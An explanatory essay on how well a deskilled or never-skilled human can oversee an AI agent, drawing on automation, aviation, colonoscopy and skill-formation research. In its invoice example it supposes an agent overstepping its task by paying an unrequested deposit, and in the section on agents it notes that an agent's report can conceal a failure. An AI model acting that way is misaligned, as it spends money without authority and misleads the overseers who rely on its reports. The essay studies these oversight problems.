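# Which oversight judgments a deskilled human supervisor can still reliably make

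## What a supervisor is asked to judge, and why skill matters to it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people watch what an AI system does and step in when something goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Researchers have studied the problem of supervising automated systems for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Offices now face it too, because companies hand whole tasks to AI agents and keep some of the people who used to do those tasks as supervisors.

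An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as email, files or payments. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), gives updating a customer database and making a payment as examples of what agents can do, and lists "unauthorised or erroneous actions" among the new risks. These are separate faults, since an agent can pay the right amount when nobody asked for the payment. A supervisor needs different knowledge to catch each one.

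The supervisor is the person who reviews, approves or stops what the agent does. The role needs real powers, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists rejecting the work, requesting evidence, narrowing the scope and authorizing the agent to resume. Often the role is not a separate job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's ordinary user is also its overseer, who pursues their own goal while granting permissions, assessing accuracy and trying to foresee consequences.

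Domain skill is the ability to do the supervised work oneself, without the AI. A supervisor may lack it because they lost it or never developed it. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review for medical educators, defines deskilling as the loss of previously acquired skills and never-skilling as the failure to develop essential competencies. An accountant who has not closed a set of books for five years risks deskilling, while a trainee who has only ever approved an agent's entries risks never-skilling. In an older sense, which goes back to Harry Braverman's work in the 1970s, "deskilling" is a management strategy of shifting work to less skilled labour to save money and gain control. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) uses "skill erosion" to avoid confusion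 with that sense, and includes in it the case where a person's learning stalls. For questions of supervision, lost skill and skill that never developed are better kept apart, because someone who once did the work may still have a sense of what a wrong entry looks like.

One person's skill can also vary from case to case. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a clinician with long general experience who meets a presentation for which they have only a weak mental pattern, or none. Similarly, a supervisor who is an expert on one invoice can be close to a novice on the next.

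Doing a task and judging it are different abilities, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats both as abilities that people may lose when they delegate. How closely the loss of judgment follows the loss of skill is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on what the supervisor has to judge. Few studies have measured this directly in people who have lost a skill. Most of the relevant evidence concerns skill loss itself, comparisons of novices with experts, or lay people with no connection to the work. A former accountant does not exactly match any of these groups, so the results from each apply to her only partly, and to different degrees.

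### Four judgments about one invoice

In a hypothetical firm, an agent pays supplier invoices. It reads each invoice, matches it with a purchase order, chooses the account and tax treatment, and schedules the payment. Its supervisor is a former accountant who has not prepared accounting entries herself since the agent took over. A roofing contractor bills the firm 18,000 euros for work on its warehouse. The supervisor could ask four quite different questions about this invoice.

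| Judgment | What she compares the agent's work with | Question about the roofing invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness check | The facts and methods of the domain | Is the tax treatment right? |
| Compliance check | A written rule | Did the firm obtain two quotes, as its purchasing rule requires? |
| Authorization | The task and permissions the agent received | Did anyone ask for this payment? |
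| Missing-context check | Facts outside the agent's view | Is the supplier in a dispute that only staff know about? |

Suppose the agent booked the bill as a repair, which deducts the whole cost from this year's taxable profit. If the contractor had in fact replaced the old roof with a better one, many tax systems would require the firm to spread the cost over several years. Nothing on the screen marks the entry as doubtful. To catch the error, the supervisor has to remember this distinction, know which facts settle it, and look for those facts in the contractor's description of the job. Each step takes domain skill, starting with recognizing that the entry needs checking.

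Checking the two-quote rule requires much less skill. She needs only the rule and the file, and someone who has never kept a ledger could do it. Rules are not always this simple to apply. If the second quote covers a smaller job than the first, someone has to decide whether it counts, and that requires knowledge of the trade.

To judge authorization, a supervisor compares the agent's action with the instruction it was given. The finance manager told the agent to pay invoices that match approved purchase orders. If the roofer's email also mentions a deposit for a second building and the agent pays it, that payment is an overreach, an action beyond the agent's assigned task, even if the deposit is correctly calculated and good value. Having access to the bank account doesn't authorize the agent to make the payment. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, recommends that organisations define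 checkpoints at which a human must approve the agent's next step, for instance when the action is high-stakes or irreversible. Such a checkpoint lets a person judge whether the payment is authorized before the money leaves.

The missing-context check differs from the other three because the agent may have handled the information it had correctly. The site manager told the roofer by telephone that the firm would withhold payment until he fixed a leak, but no document records the call. An agent with a perfect command of tax law would still pay, and so would any reviewer who worked only from the agent's file. The supervisor's place in the organisation helps her here because it affects whom she talks to and what she overhears. Accounting skill may still help her judge which sort of fact to ask about.

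An invoice can pass any three of these checks and fail the fourth. If a firm records only that "a human approved it", nobody can tell afterwards which of the four questions the human had in mind.

According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds when the relevant cues are available to the overseer and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. In the dispute over the leak, the first condition fails because the cue is absent from everything the agent shows. In the tax error, the cue is available because the contractor's description is in the file, but the second or third condition fails unless the overseer knows what "replacement" implies. Better displays and fuller records can supply missing cues, but they help less when the overseer reads the decisive line and lacks the skill to see why it matters.

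### Hits and false alarms

A supervisor can catch faults by judging well or just by objecting often, so measuring their judgment requires both the hit rate, which is the share of faulty items they flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items they flag. If 10 of 200 invoices contain tax errors, and the former accountant flags 8 of them along with 19 of the 190 sound ones, her hit rate is 80% and her false-alarm rate is 10%.

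Both terms come from signal detection theory, a framework for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. The theory combines the two rates into a sensitivity index, d′ = z(H) − z(FA), where H is the hit rate, FA is the false-alarm rate, and z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve. The accountant's index is about 2.1. A person who flags invoices at random has equal rates and an index of zero. If a scare makes the accountant more suspicious, and her hit rate rises to 95% and her false-alarm rate to 32%, her index is still about 2.1. She catches more errors because she flags more invoices of every kind, and her colleagues have to deal with about 61 needless queries instead of 19.

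The distinction matters for deskilling because several things can lower a hit rate. Lost skill makes faulty and sound items look more alike, which lowers the index. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, may instead lower both rates, because the supervisor lets more items through, both faulty and sound. Someone who sees only the missed errors cannot tell which has happened.

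### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of why a supervisor's position is difficult is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. This short paper is about process plants under automatic control, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge reports no experiment of her own and argues from earlier studies of operators and her knowledge of control rooms.

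She argues that a designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates their work, except for the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. This leaves the operators with an arbitrary collection of duties, mainly checking that the automatic system works properly and calling for help or taking over when it does not.

Taking over a process requires skill. An experienced operator can change the level of a process with few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new value. An inexperienced one overshoots, and the output swings around the target. Bainbridge writes that physical skills decline without practice, so a once-experienced operator may be inexperienced after a long time monitoring. This loss is worse because people take over when something is already wrong and they need more skill than usual.

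Knowledge also depends on use. People retrieve what they know more efficiently when they use it often; Bainbridge gives the example of a subject someone once passed an exam in and has ignored since. This kind of knowledge also develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises is a poor substitute, because learners have no framework that gives the material meaning and cannot connect it to the rest of the task. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have, a problem that later became known as never-skilling.

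The monitor also lacks a current picture of the process, which past training can't supply. Operators in manual control keep in mind the results of their earlier predictions and decisions about the plant, and this knowledge takes time to build. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A monitor who has to act suddenly does so on minimal information. Barry Strauch's *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a retrospective that borrows Bainbridge's title, cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated version. The experiment compared two roles, so it supports Bainbridge's claim about involvement in the work more than her claim about skill lost over years.

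Bainbridge then considers monitoring alone and asks "whether monitoring can be done by an unskilled operator". She names several obstacles, only some of them related to skill, but doesn't give a yes-or-no answer.

Limits on attention affect everybody. Vigilance studies have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge concludes that people cannot watch for unlikely abnormalities and that automatic alarms must do it, which raises the question of who notices when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. She also rejects artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system.

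Skill matters in complex modes of operation because the monitor has to know what correct behaviour looks like. In a batch process, for example, a reading that is fine at one stage means trouble at another. The monitor needs special training or a special display to know which values are right at each stage. The roofing invoice poses the same difficulty, since "repair" is a valid tax category for some other job.

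Her last obstacle is that monitoring the computer is "an impossible task", for two reasons. First, if a designer can fully specify a set of decisions, a computer will make them faster than a person, take more dimensions into account and apply more accurate criteria. A person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at some "meta-level" whether its decisions seem "acceptable". Second, if the plant installed the computer because human judgement and intuitive reasoning were inadequate for the job, the monitor has only that inadequate judgement to measure the computer against. When the monitor's judgement and the computer disagree, the monitor has no good reason to side with either.

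Each part of the conclusion has a condition that is easy to overlook when quoting it. The first part concerns checking in real time. An accountant with a free afternoon and the full file can rework a single entry at her own pace, and Bainbridge herself remarks at the end of the paper that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The second part depends on why the organisation automated. A firm that bought its agent to save on salaries may have had competent accountants, whose judgement was a usable standard when the agent arrived. Deskilling can remove that standard afterwards. On this reading, the second part may come to apply to a supervisor even if it did not at first.

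Bainbridge argues that if organisations insist on a human checking the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them using methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who doubts a decision cannot trace back through the steps to find where the disagreement begins. She also warns that written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so operators have to fill the gaps. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Skill at the compliance check does not prepare a supervisor for situations that the rule's author did not foresee.

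### From the control room to the agent

How far the argument extends to AI agents is uncertain. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls the argument's application to software agents "analogical rather than measured". Bainbridge had in mind a computer that follows rules its designers wrote down. An agent built on a language model has no complete set of such rules for deciding whether a roof is a repair, so the supervisor has none to verify, at any speed. The firm's two-quote rule does fit her description, and by her reasoning a computer should check it. The settings also differ in urgency, since an invoice can usually wait until tomorrow, unlike an unstable reactor.

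The volume of material to review brings back some of the time pressure. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who face intermediate actions and outputs "generated faster than they can meaningfully review them", scattered across plans, tool calls and messages between components. An agent's account of its own work can also mislead, for example when a report conceals a failure. Bainbridge had noticed a similar problem in physical processes, where automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

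Her point about the missing standard has carried over most directly to AI. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that developers build many AI systems to outperform human experts, and that the people whose imperfections a system should overcome then become its overseers. The paper's example is medical diagnostics. The condition about motive applies here too, and more workplaces will meet it as agents improve.

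The invoice supervisor has a fairly close parallel in real life. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that in 2008 adopted software to calculate the depreciation of clients' fixed assets (buildings, machinery, cars) and prepare the tax reports. The accountants remained legally responsible for those reports, but in time they began sending them to the tax agency without examining them further. One described copying the software's suggested replies when the agency had questions. The software could display the logic behind its figures, but the accountants rarely looked at it. They said the software worked impeccably, and Bainbridge expected monitoring to lapse under just that condition. The loss of skill came to light only when managers replaced the software in 2015. The study covers one firm and relies largely on what people recalled in interviews. Because the software made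 so few mistakes, the case shows that the accountants stopped checking but not how many errors they would have missed.

Two of the accountants had joined the department around the time the software arrived. They knew the standard cases, but the finer points could be learned only by doing the work, and they had little incentive to learn them because the software handled them. One recalled tuning out during internal training. Their older colleagues had learned the job before the software took it over. A firm that now gives its invoices to an agent can still appoint a former accountant to supervise the agent, but when she retires, her replacement may never have prepared a tax entry.

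## What fades when a skill goes unused

Domain skill consists of separate abilities that fade at different rates. An accountant who has stopped preparing entries may still see at once that a column does not add up, long after she has forgotten which facts make roof work an improvement rather than a repair. To estimate what a supervisor has lost, one has to consider how well she learned each part of the job and whether reviewing the agent's work still gives her practice in it.

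Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer found this uneven loss in an aviation experiment published in 1971. They trained people to fly on instruments, had them stop flying altogether and tested them four months later. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, report that these pilots' hand-eye skills (scanning the instruments and working the controls) held up surprisingly well if they had learned them thoroughly, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. The cognitive skills included recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which steps remained, picturing where the aircraft was and recognizing an abnormal situation.

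A supervisor's situation is different because she keeps watching the work after she stops doing it. Casner and colleagues asked whether watching is enough to keep the skill.

### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots were tested in a flight simulator at NASA. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 623 of them in the previous year, but had done little of that flying unaided. Only two said they at least sometimes switched off both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. None practised navigating by radio beacons without a route from the flight management computer.

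The pilots could still fly well by hand. During arrival, with neither aid, they missed 1 of 48 course assignments, 7 of 48 speed assignments and 5 of 48 altitude assignments. With the autopilot on, they missed 0, 4 and 1, but the differences were not statistically significant. Sixteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest decline, and the researchers describe some rustiness.

Navigation was much worse. Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the radio beacon correctly and 15 reached it, so they remembered how to work the equipment. They made more errors when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot land must break off the approach, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the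 whole sequence without an error.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that announces failures, then made the pilot's altimeter lag, skewed the heading indicator and blocked the sensors behind every airspeed reading in the cockpit. A copilot working for the researchers carried out orders but didn't point anything out.

| Faulty instrument | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
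|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from their assigned heading |
| All airspeed indicators | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

In the first two failures, at least one cockpit instrument still read correctly. All five pilots who did not cross-check the altimeter left their assigned altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who did cross-check it. More pilots diagnosed this fault than visibly checked for it, perhaps because drifting more than 300 feet set off an alert. Diagnosing a fault did not always lead to handling it well. Fifteen pilots worked out that the airspeed readings were unreliable, yet half of the 16 triggered the stall warning between four and 13 times, and only five added thrust at the first warning.

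### Noticing and diagnosing

A supervisor can notice that something is wrong without being able to diagnose it. Noticing is enough to stop a payment and send it to someone who knows more, but someone has to diagnose the fault before the firm can correct the entry or tell whether last month's forty payments contain the same mistake. Nearly all the pilots noticed the problem, and the skill losses came in the steps after that.

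This does not show that noticing generally survives deskilling, because the pilots had help that many supervisors lack. The lagging altimeter conflicted with other displays, which made the fault visible, and people in a research simulator expect something to go wrong. An invoice whose total differs from the purchase order creates a similar conflict, but the roof that the agent booked as a repair does not, because all the figures agree. Noticing a fault like this takes the same knowledge as diagnosing it, so the two abilities should fade together. The pilots noticed nearly every fault, but Casner and colleagues do not report how often they also raised false alarms.

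The study also leaves unclear how much of this is deskilling. The researchers tested everyone in a single day, with no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacons, so they inferred forgetting from what the pilots remembered of their training. For navigation this is fairly convincing, since all 16 recalled considerable training with radio beacons. Only 13 recalled considerable training with puzzling instrument readings, so the other three may never have had much of that skill to lose. The seven who at least sometimes practised with such readings in their airline's refresher training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that this training covers only a few familiar failures.

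### The dispute over colonoscopy

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, had the earlier baseline that the pilot study lacked. They examined records from four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen during colonoscopy, the inspection of the large bowel with a camera. The AI was on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did part of their work without it.

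The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. In examinations without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% in roughly the three months before the AI was introduced (795 examinations) to 22.4% in the three months after (648 examinations). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result.

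Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, collect the objections. The patients before and after differed, nobody recorded how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera (which is when they look for polyps), and only 19 doctors took part. The later group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, which makes the decline more striking, but it was also slightly younger. A bigger problem, which Budzyń and colleagues report themselves, is that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and a different mix of patients could lower the detection rate without any change in the doctors. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

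Margondai and colleagues find it hard to reconcile real skill loss with the secondary outcomes, which did not decline significantly. The average number of adenomas per examination is weak evidence against skill loss, because it fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same one-fifth drop as in the detection rate. The decline missed statistical significance (p = 0.071), probably because such counts vary widely between patients. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, is stronger evidence. Doctors found them in about six per hundred examinations, the same rate as before, so any extra growths they overlooked were probably less dangerous ones.

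Even if the AI caused the decline, "deskilling" may be the wrong name for it. Doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience seem unlikely to forget what a polyp looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they worked without the AI. In a letter with the same title as the article, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool reliably does it, and turn their attention to something else, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Nobody measured attention in the Polish centres, so we cannot tell from the data which explanation is better. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating.

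Two later studies found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI held steady. Doctors with high detection rates at the start kept them, and those with low rates showed no significant change. The study's length is a weakness, because doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which would mask a loss.

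Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) make that criticism in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The odds ratio (the odds of finding such a polyp afterwards divided by the odds before) was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but is compatible with a smaller decline. The Polish estimate is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The seven less experienced doctors showed no significant change either, but they had gained about 17 months of experience between the first and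 last phases, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

The results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI had gone, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, and they suggest that the effect may wear off. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a supervisor, who will still be using the agent. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may have kept practising because they never relied on the AI, which did not raise their detection rate even when it was on. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that most of those late in their careers distrusted the alerts and stopped using the tool.

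Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, classes the evidence for lost skill as only a "signal". The review appraises nine studies, including the Polish one but neither of the later two, which weaken the case for lost skill further. The colonoscopy research shows a possible drop in performance while AI is in regular use, but it does not establish a loss of skill that continues after that use ends.

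### Skill that never forms

Evidence on never-skilling comes from experiments where people learn something new with AI available. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme hosted the research, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

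The quiz tested the skills needed to oversee code and left out code writing. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong and why, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin explain that both groups read plenty of code during the tasks, but the group without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them. They did not plan this breakdown in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result, but it resembles what happened to the pilots, who could work their equipment but struggled to sort out conflicting readings. A supervisor may be able to follow an agent's work line by line and still fail to find the fault in it.

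How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four participants who had the AI write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to fix or verify their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and resolved errors themselves averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the gaps in scores may reflect differences between the people more than the effects of how they used it.

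Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. They were competent but lacked one new skill. A former accountant can be in the same position if tax law changes after the agent takes over, because she may be deskilled in the old rules and never-skilled in the new ones.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which some could buy hints from a simulated AI that was always right. When the researchers used scores from the middle period to predict how people would later do without hints, they overestimated those who had bought hints and underestimated those who had not. A supervisor's good results with an agent's help are therefore a poor guide to what she could do alone.

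People with the cheapest hints also improved less than people with none, though the difference was significant only by a lenient standard (p < 0.10, one-sided). In the final phase they were as accurate as the others but slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92. If supervisors lose skill in the same way, the loss would show when they had a long queue to work through, but not on a test without time pressure. In the study's model, people gained more skill when they spent more of their time working alone before asking for help, and the number of requests made no clear difference.

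Some tools improve their users' skills, as calculators did for students in two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, that Margondai and colleagues cite. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but an agent can take over that decision too. Whether this difference means that agents weaken their users' skills is an open question.

### Effort and attention

A person can also perform badly after using AI without having lost a skill or failed to learn one. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized trials with 1,222 lay people. Some had an AI assistant that gave correct answers on request, and the researchers removed it without warning before the last three problems. In the first trial, on fractions, the people who had used the AI solved 57% of those problems and skipped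 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

In that trial, the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with an AI could pass this filter. The second trial used a test beforehand instead, and the gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%), with no significant difference in skipping. In the third, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% and the others 89%, and the difference in skipping returned (8% against 1%).

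Adults do not forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so forgetting does not explain the gap. Part of it probably reflects practice, since the people without AI had just worked through a dozen problems by themselves. The skipping suggests reduced effort, because wrong answers carried no penalty and anyone could have tried. It is unclear how far this applies to a paid supervisor, since the participants' pay did not depend on their answers. The researchers also tested them immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

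Skill may also fade because pilots stop paying attention. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked their pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew with neither autopilot nor flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and triggered more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots who stop following the automation in their heads lose the mental practice that would have preserved their skill. But an inattentive pilot would also make more errors on the day of the test with skills fully intact, and a single session with 16 people cannot separate the two explanations.

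In the accounting firm that Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied, lost skills, skills never learned and inattention occurred together. The researchers argue that complacency made the accountants less aware of what the software was doing and worse at maintaining their own competence and assessing the results. Each lapse can worsen the others, because a person who doesn't look at the work gets no practice from it.

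A missed error does not by itself show why the supervisor missed it. Suppose someone tells the former accountant that the roofing entry contains a mistake and gives her an hour to find it. If she finds it, she has the skill, and she originally missed the mistake through lack of attention or effort. If she cannot, she lacks the skill, and her work history will suggest whether she ever had it. Whether she had it matters in practice because people usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, as Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in his memory experiments in the 1880s.

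### What a person can learn from reviewing

Reviewing is also a kind of experience, so a supervisor might hope to build or keep good judgment by doing it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had opposite starting points, since Kahneman had studied errors of judgment and Klein had studied the successes of experts such as fire commanders. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experience produces judgment worth trusting only under two conditions. The environment must be regular, meaning that cues a person can perceive are reliably connected to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn these connections through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Fire commanders usually meet both conditions. People who pick stocks fail the first, however long they practise. People can feel sure of themselves when neither condition holds,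 so their confidence doesn't show whether their judgment is good.

The former accountant formed her intuitions under fairly good conditions, because a senior colleague or a ledger that would not balance soon revealed her mistakes. Her remaining intuitions deserve some trust as long as the regularities behind them still hold, but those regularities may not hold for the agent's work. She learned to recognize mistakes made by people, whose errors often come with other signs of haste or confusion, while an agent can make an elementary error in an otherwise flawless entry.

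Her successor, who only reviews, may work in an equally regular environment but gets lopsided feedback. A colleague will tell him within the day if he flags a sound invoice, but if he approves a faulty one, he may not find out until a tax audit several years later, if at all. Because he hears about his false alarms and seldom about his misses, he will tend to flag less with experience. Updates to the agent add to the problem, because the signs of poor work in one version may not indicate it in the next. This is a prediction from Kahneman and Klein's conditions and still needs testing, since they did not study people who supervise AI.

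They also observe that a person can be expert in some parts of a job and not in others. An auditor who is excellent with hard figures may be much weaker at spotting fraud. A supervisor's good judgment in one part of the job is therefore only limited evidence of good judgment in the rest.

### An estimate for the former accountant

These findings suggest the estimates below for someone who hasn't done the work for several years. The estimates extrapolate from pilots, programmers and puzzle solvers to office workers, and nobody has tested them on accountants.

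| Part of the skill | Does reviewing exercise it? | Likely state |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing that two figures disagree | Yes, every day | Largely intact |
| Operating familiar accounting software | Seldom | Mostly intact, like the pilots' handling of the radio beacons |
| Keeping track of unpaid deposits, credits and unbilled work | No, the agent does it | Much weaker, like the pilots' navigation |
| Noticing a plausible but wrong tax treatment | Only if she questions each entry | Weaker, and she may not know it |
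| Working out why an entry is wrong and what else it affects | Only if she traces errors herself | Weaker and slower |
| Applying rules that came in after the agent | Only if she studies them | Perhaps never gained |

The middle column deserves the most scrutiny because it depends on how the supervisor reviews. If she works out her own tax treatment before looking at the agent's answer, she is still practising that skill, but if she just reads the answer and finds it reasonable, she is only practising reading.

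### Why a novice is an imperfect stand-in

Much of the evidence on particular judgments comes from comparing novices with experts. These comparisons are most useful when they find no difference. If novices do as well as experts at a judgment, it probably doesn't depend on domain skill, so losing that skill should do little harm. But a deskilled expert can do worse than a novice. A novice asked about the roof will look up the current rule, while the former accountant may confidently apply the one she remembers from before the last reform.

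When experts do better than novices, the result is harder to use, because something other than skill may explain it. Experts are usually older, and people who were bad at the work may have left it. Experience can also be a poor measure of ability. In the study by Pedersen and colleagues, the less experienced doctors found polyps of the relevant size more often than the experienced ones even before the AI was introduced (31.9% against 28.3%). The researchers suggest that the less experienced doctors may have inspected the bowel more carefully or overestimated the size of what they found. The two groups also saw somewhat different patients. Studies of lay people are even less direct evidence, since their participants have neither the training nor the responsibilities of the job.

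Even a clean comparison of beginners with practising experts gives only a range for a deskilled expert, who will usually fall somewhere between the two, but at a different point for each part of the work. In the 747 simulator, the airline pilots could mostly still hold an altitude by hand but had serious trouble navigating by radio beacon. A beginner could have done neither, so comparing beginners with experts would have revealed a large gap in both skills, but not which one the pilots would lose.

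## Checking whether the work is correct, without help

A supervisor checking an agent's work without help has the output, the source documents and a calculator, but no second AI system or proof checker. Anyone can spot some errors this way, but finding others takes nearly as much skill as doing the work. How much her lost skill harms the check therefore depends on the kind of error.

### When checking is easier than doing

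Someone who could never have solved a sudoku can check a completed one in a minute or two. They will catch any mistake by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9, and that the solver didn't change the printed digits. In computer science, NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, however long they take to find.

Accountants use a similar check, the bank reconciliation, to compare the cash balance in the firm's ledger with the bank's statement. If the ledger shows 42,300 euros, the statement shows 45,800, and the bank has yet to process 3,500 euros of payments, the two agree. The bank keeps its own records, so an error in the ledger's cash balance will usually show up as a difference. But the reconciliation covers only cash. The roofer's 18,000 euros left the account whether the job was a repair or an improvement, so the balances agree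 even if the ledger puts the job in the wrong category.

Both checks work because somebody has stated in advance what a right answer must satisfy, which nobody can do for most diagnoses. Sánchez suggests that a clinician can easily inspect a spot that an AI has marked on an image, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This hypothesis fits a trial by Goh and colleagues that the review describes. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access could get better answers from GPT-4 than their own but barely improved, perhaps because they could not tell which answers to accept.

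Omissions are also hard to check for. A lawyer may find every clause of an agent's draft contract sound and still overlook that it puts no limit on the client's liability. To notice the omission, the lawyer has to know what such a contract should contain.

Unstated assumptions cause the same difficulty. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes short programs with planted bugs. One program calculated insurance premiums as if every year had 365 days, though the convention is to use the actual number. The program runs and its arithmetic is right, so only someone who knows the convention can see the fault. The reviewers were AI models. Claude found all five textbook bugs on every run, but detection rates for bugs that broke a convention ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the convention and the model. Human reviewers may do better or worse, but they also need to know the convention.

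Approving work is harder than rejecting it, because a reviewer can reject a contract after finding one fault but has to rule out every fault that matters before approving it. So a supervisor can be right every time she objects and still miss most errors.

### Sorting the questions

An agent's output usually contains several claims that need different checks. A supervisor can take each claim separately and try the checks on this list in order until one shows whether the claim is correct.

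1. Can she test it by its result? She runs the program or tries the link. This takes little domain skill, provided that the result arrives before an error does harm and that a failure would be visible.
2. Can she recompute it? She works out the figure again from the source documents, with a method she knows to be right. If she starts from the agent's own inputs, she will catch only slips in the arithmetic.
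3. Can she compare it with an independent source, such as a bank statement, a signed contract or a published tax rate? A summary that the agent wrote is not independent, and a second agent built on a similar model may make the same mistake.
4. If none of these settles the claim, only expertise can. The reviewer has to judge it much as she would if she were doing the work.

The procedure can fail at the first step, because the supervisor has to recognize each claim before she can sort it. If she doesn't know that "repair" is a contestable tax category, she will see only an amount and a date to check.

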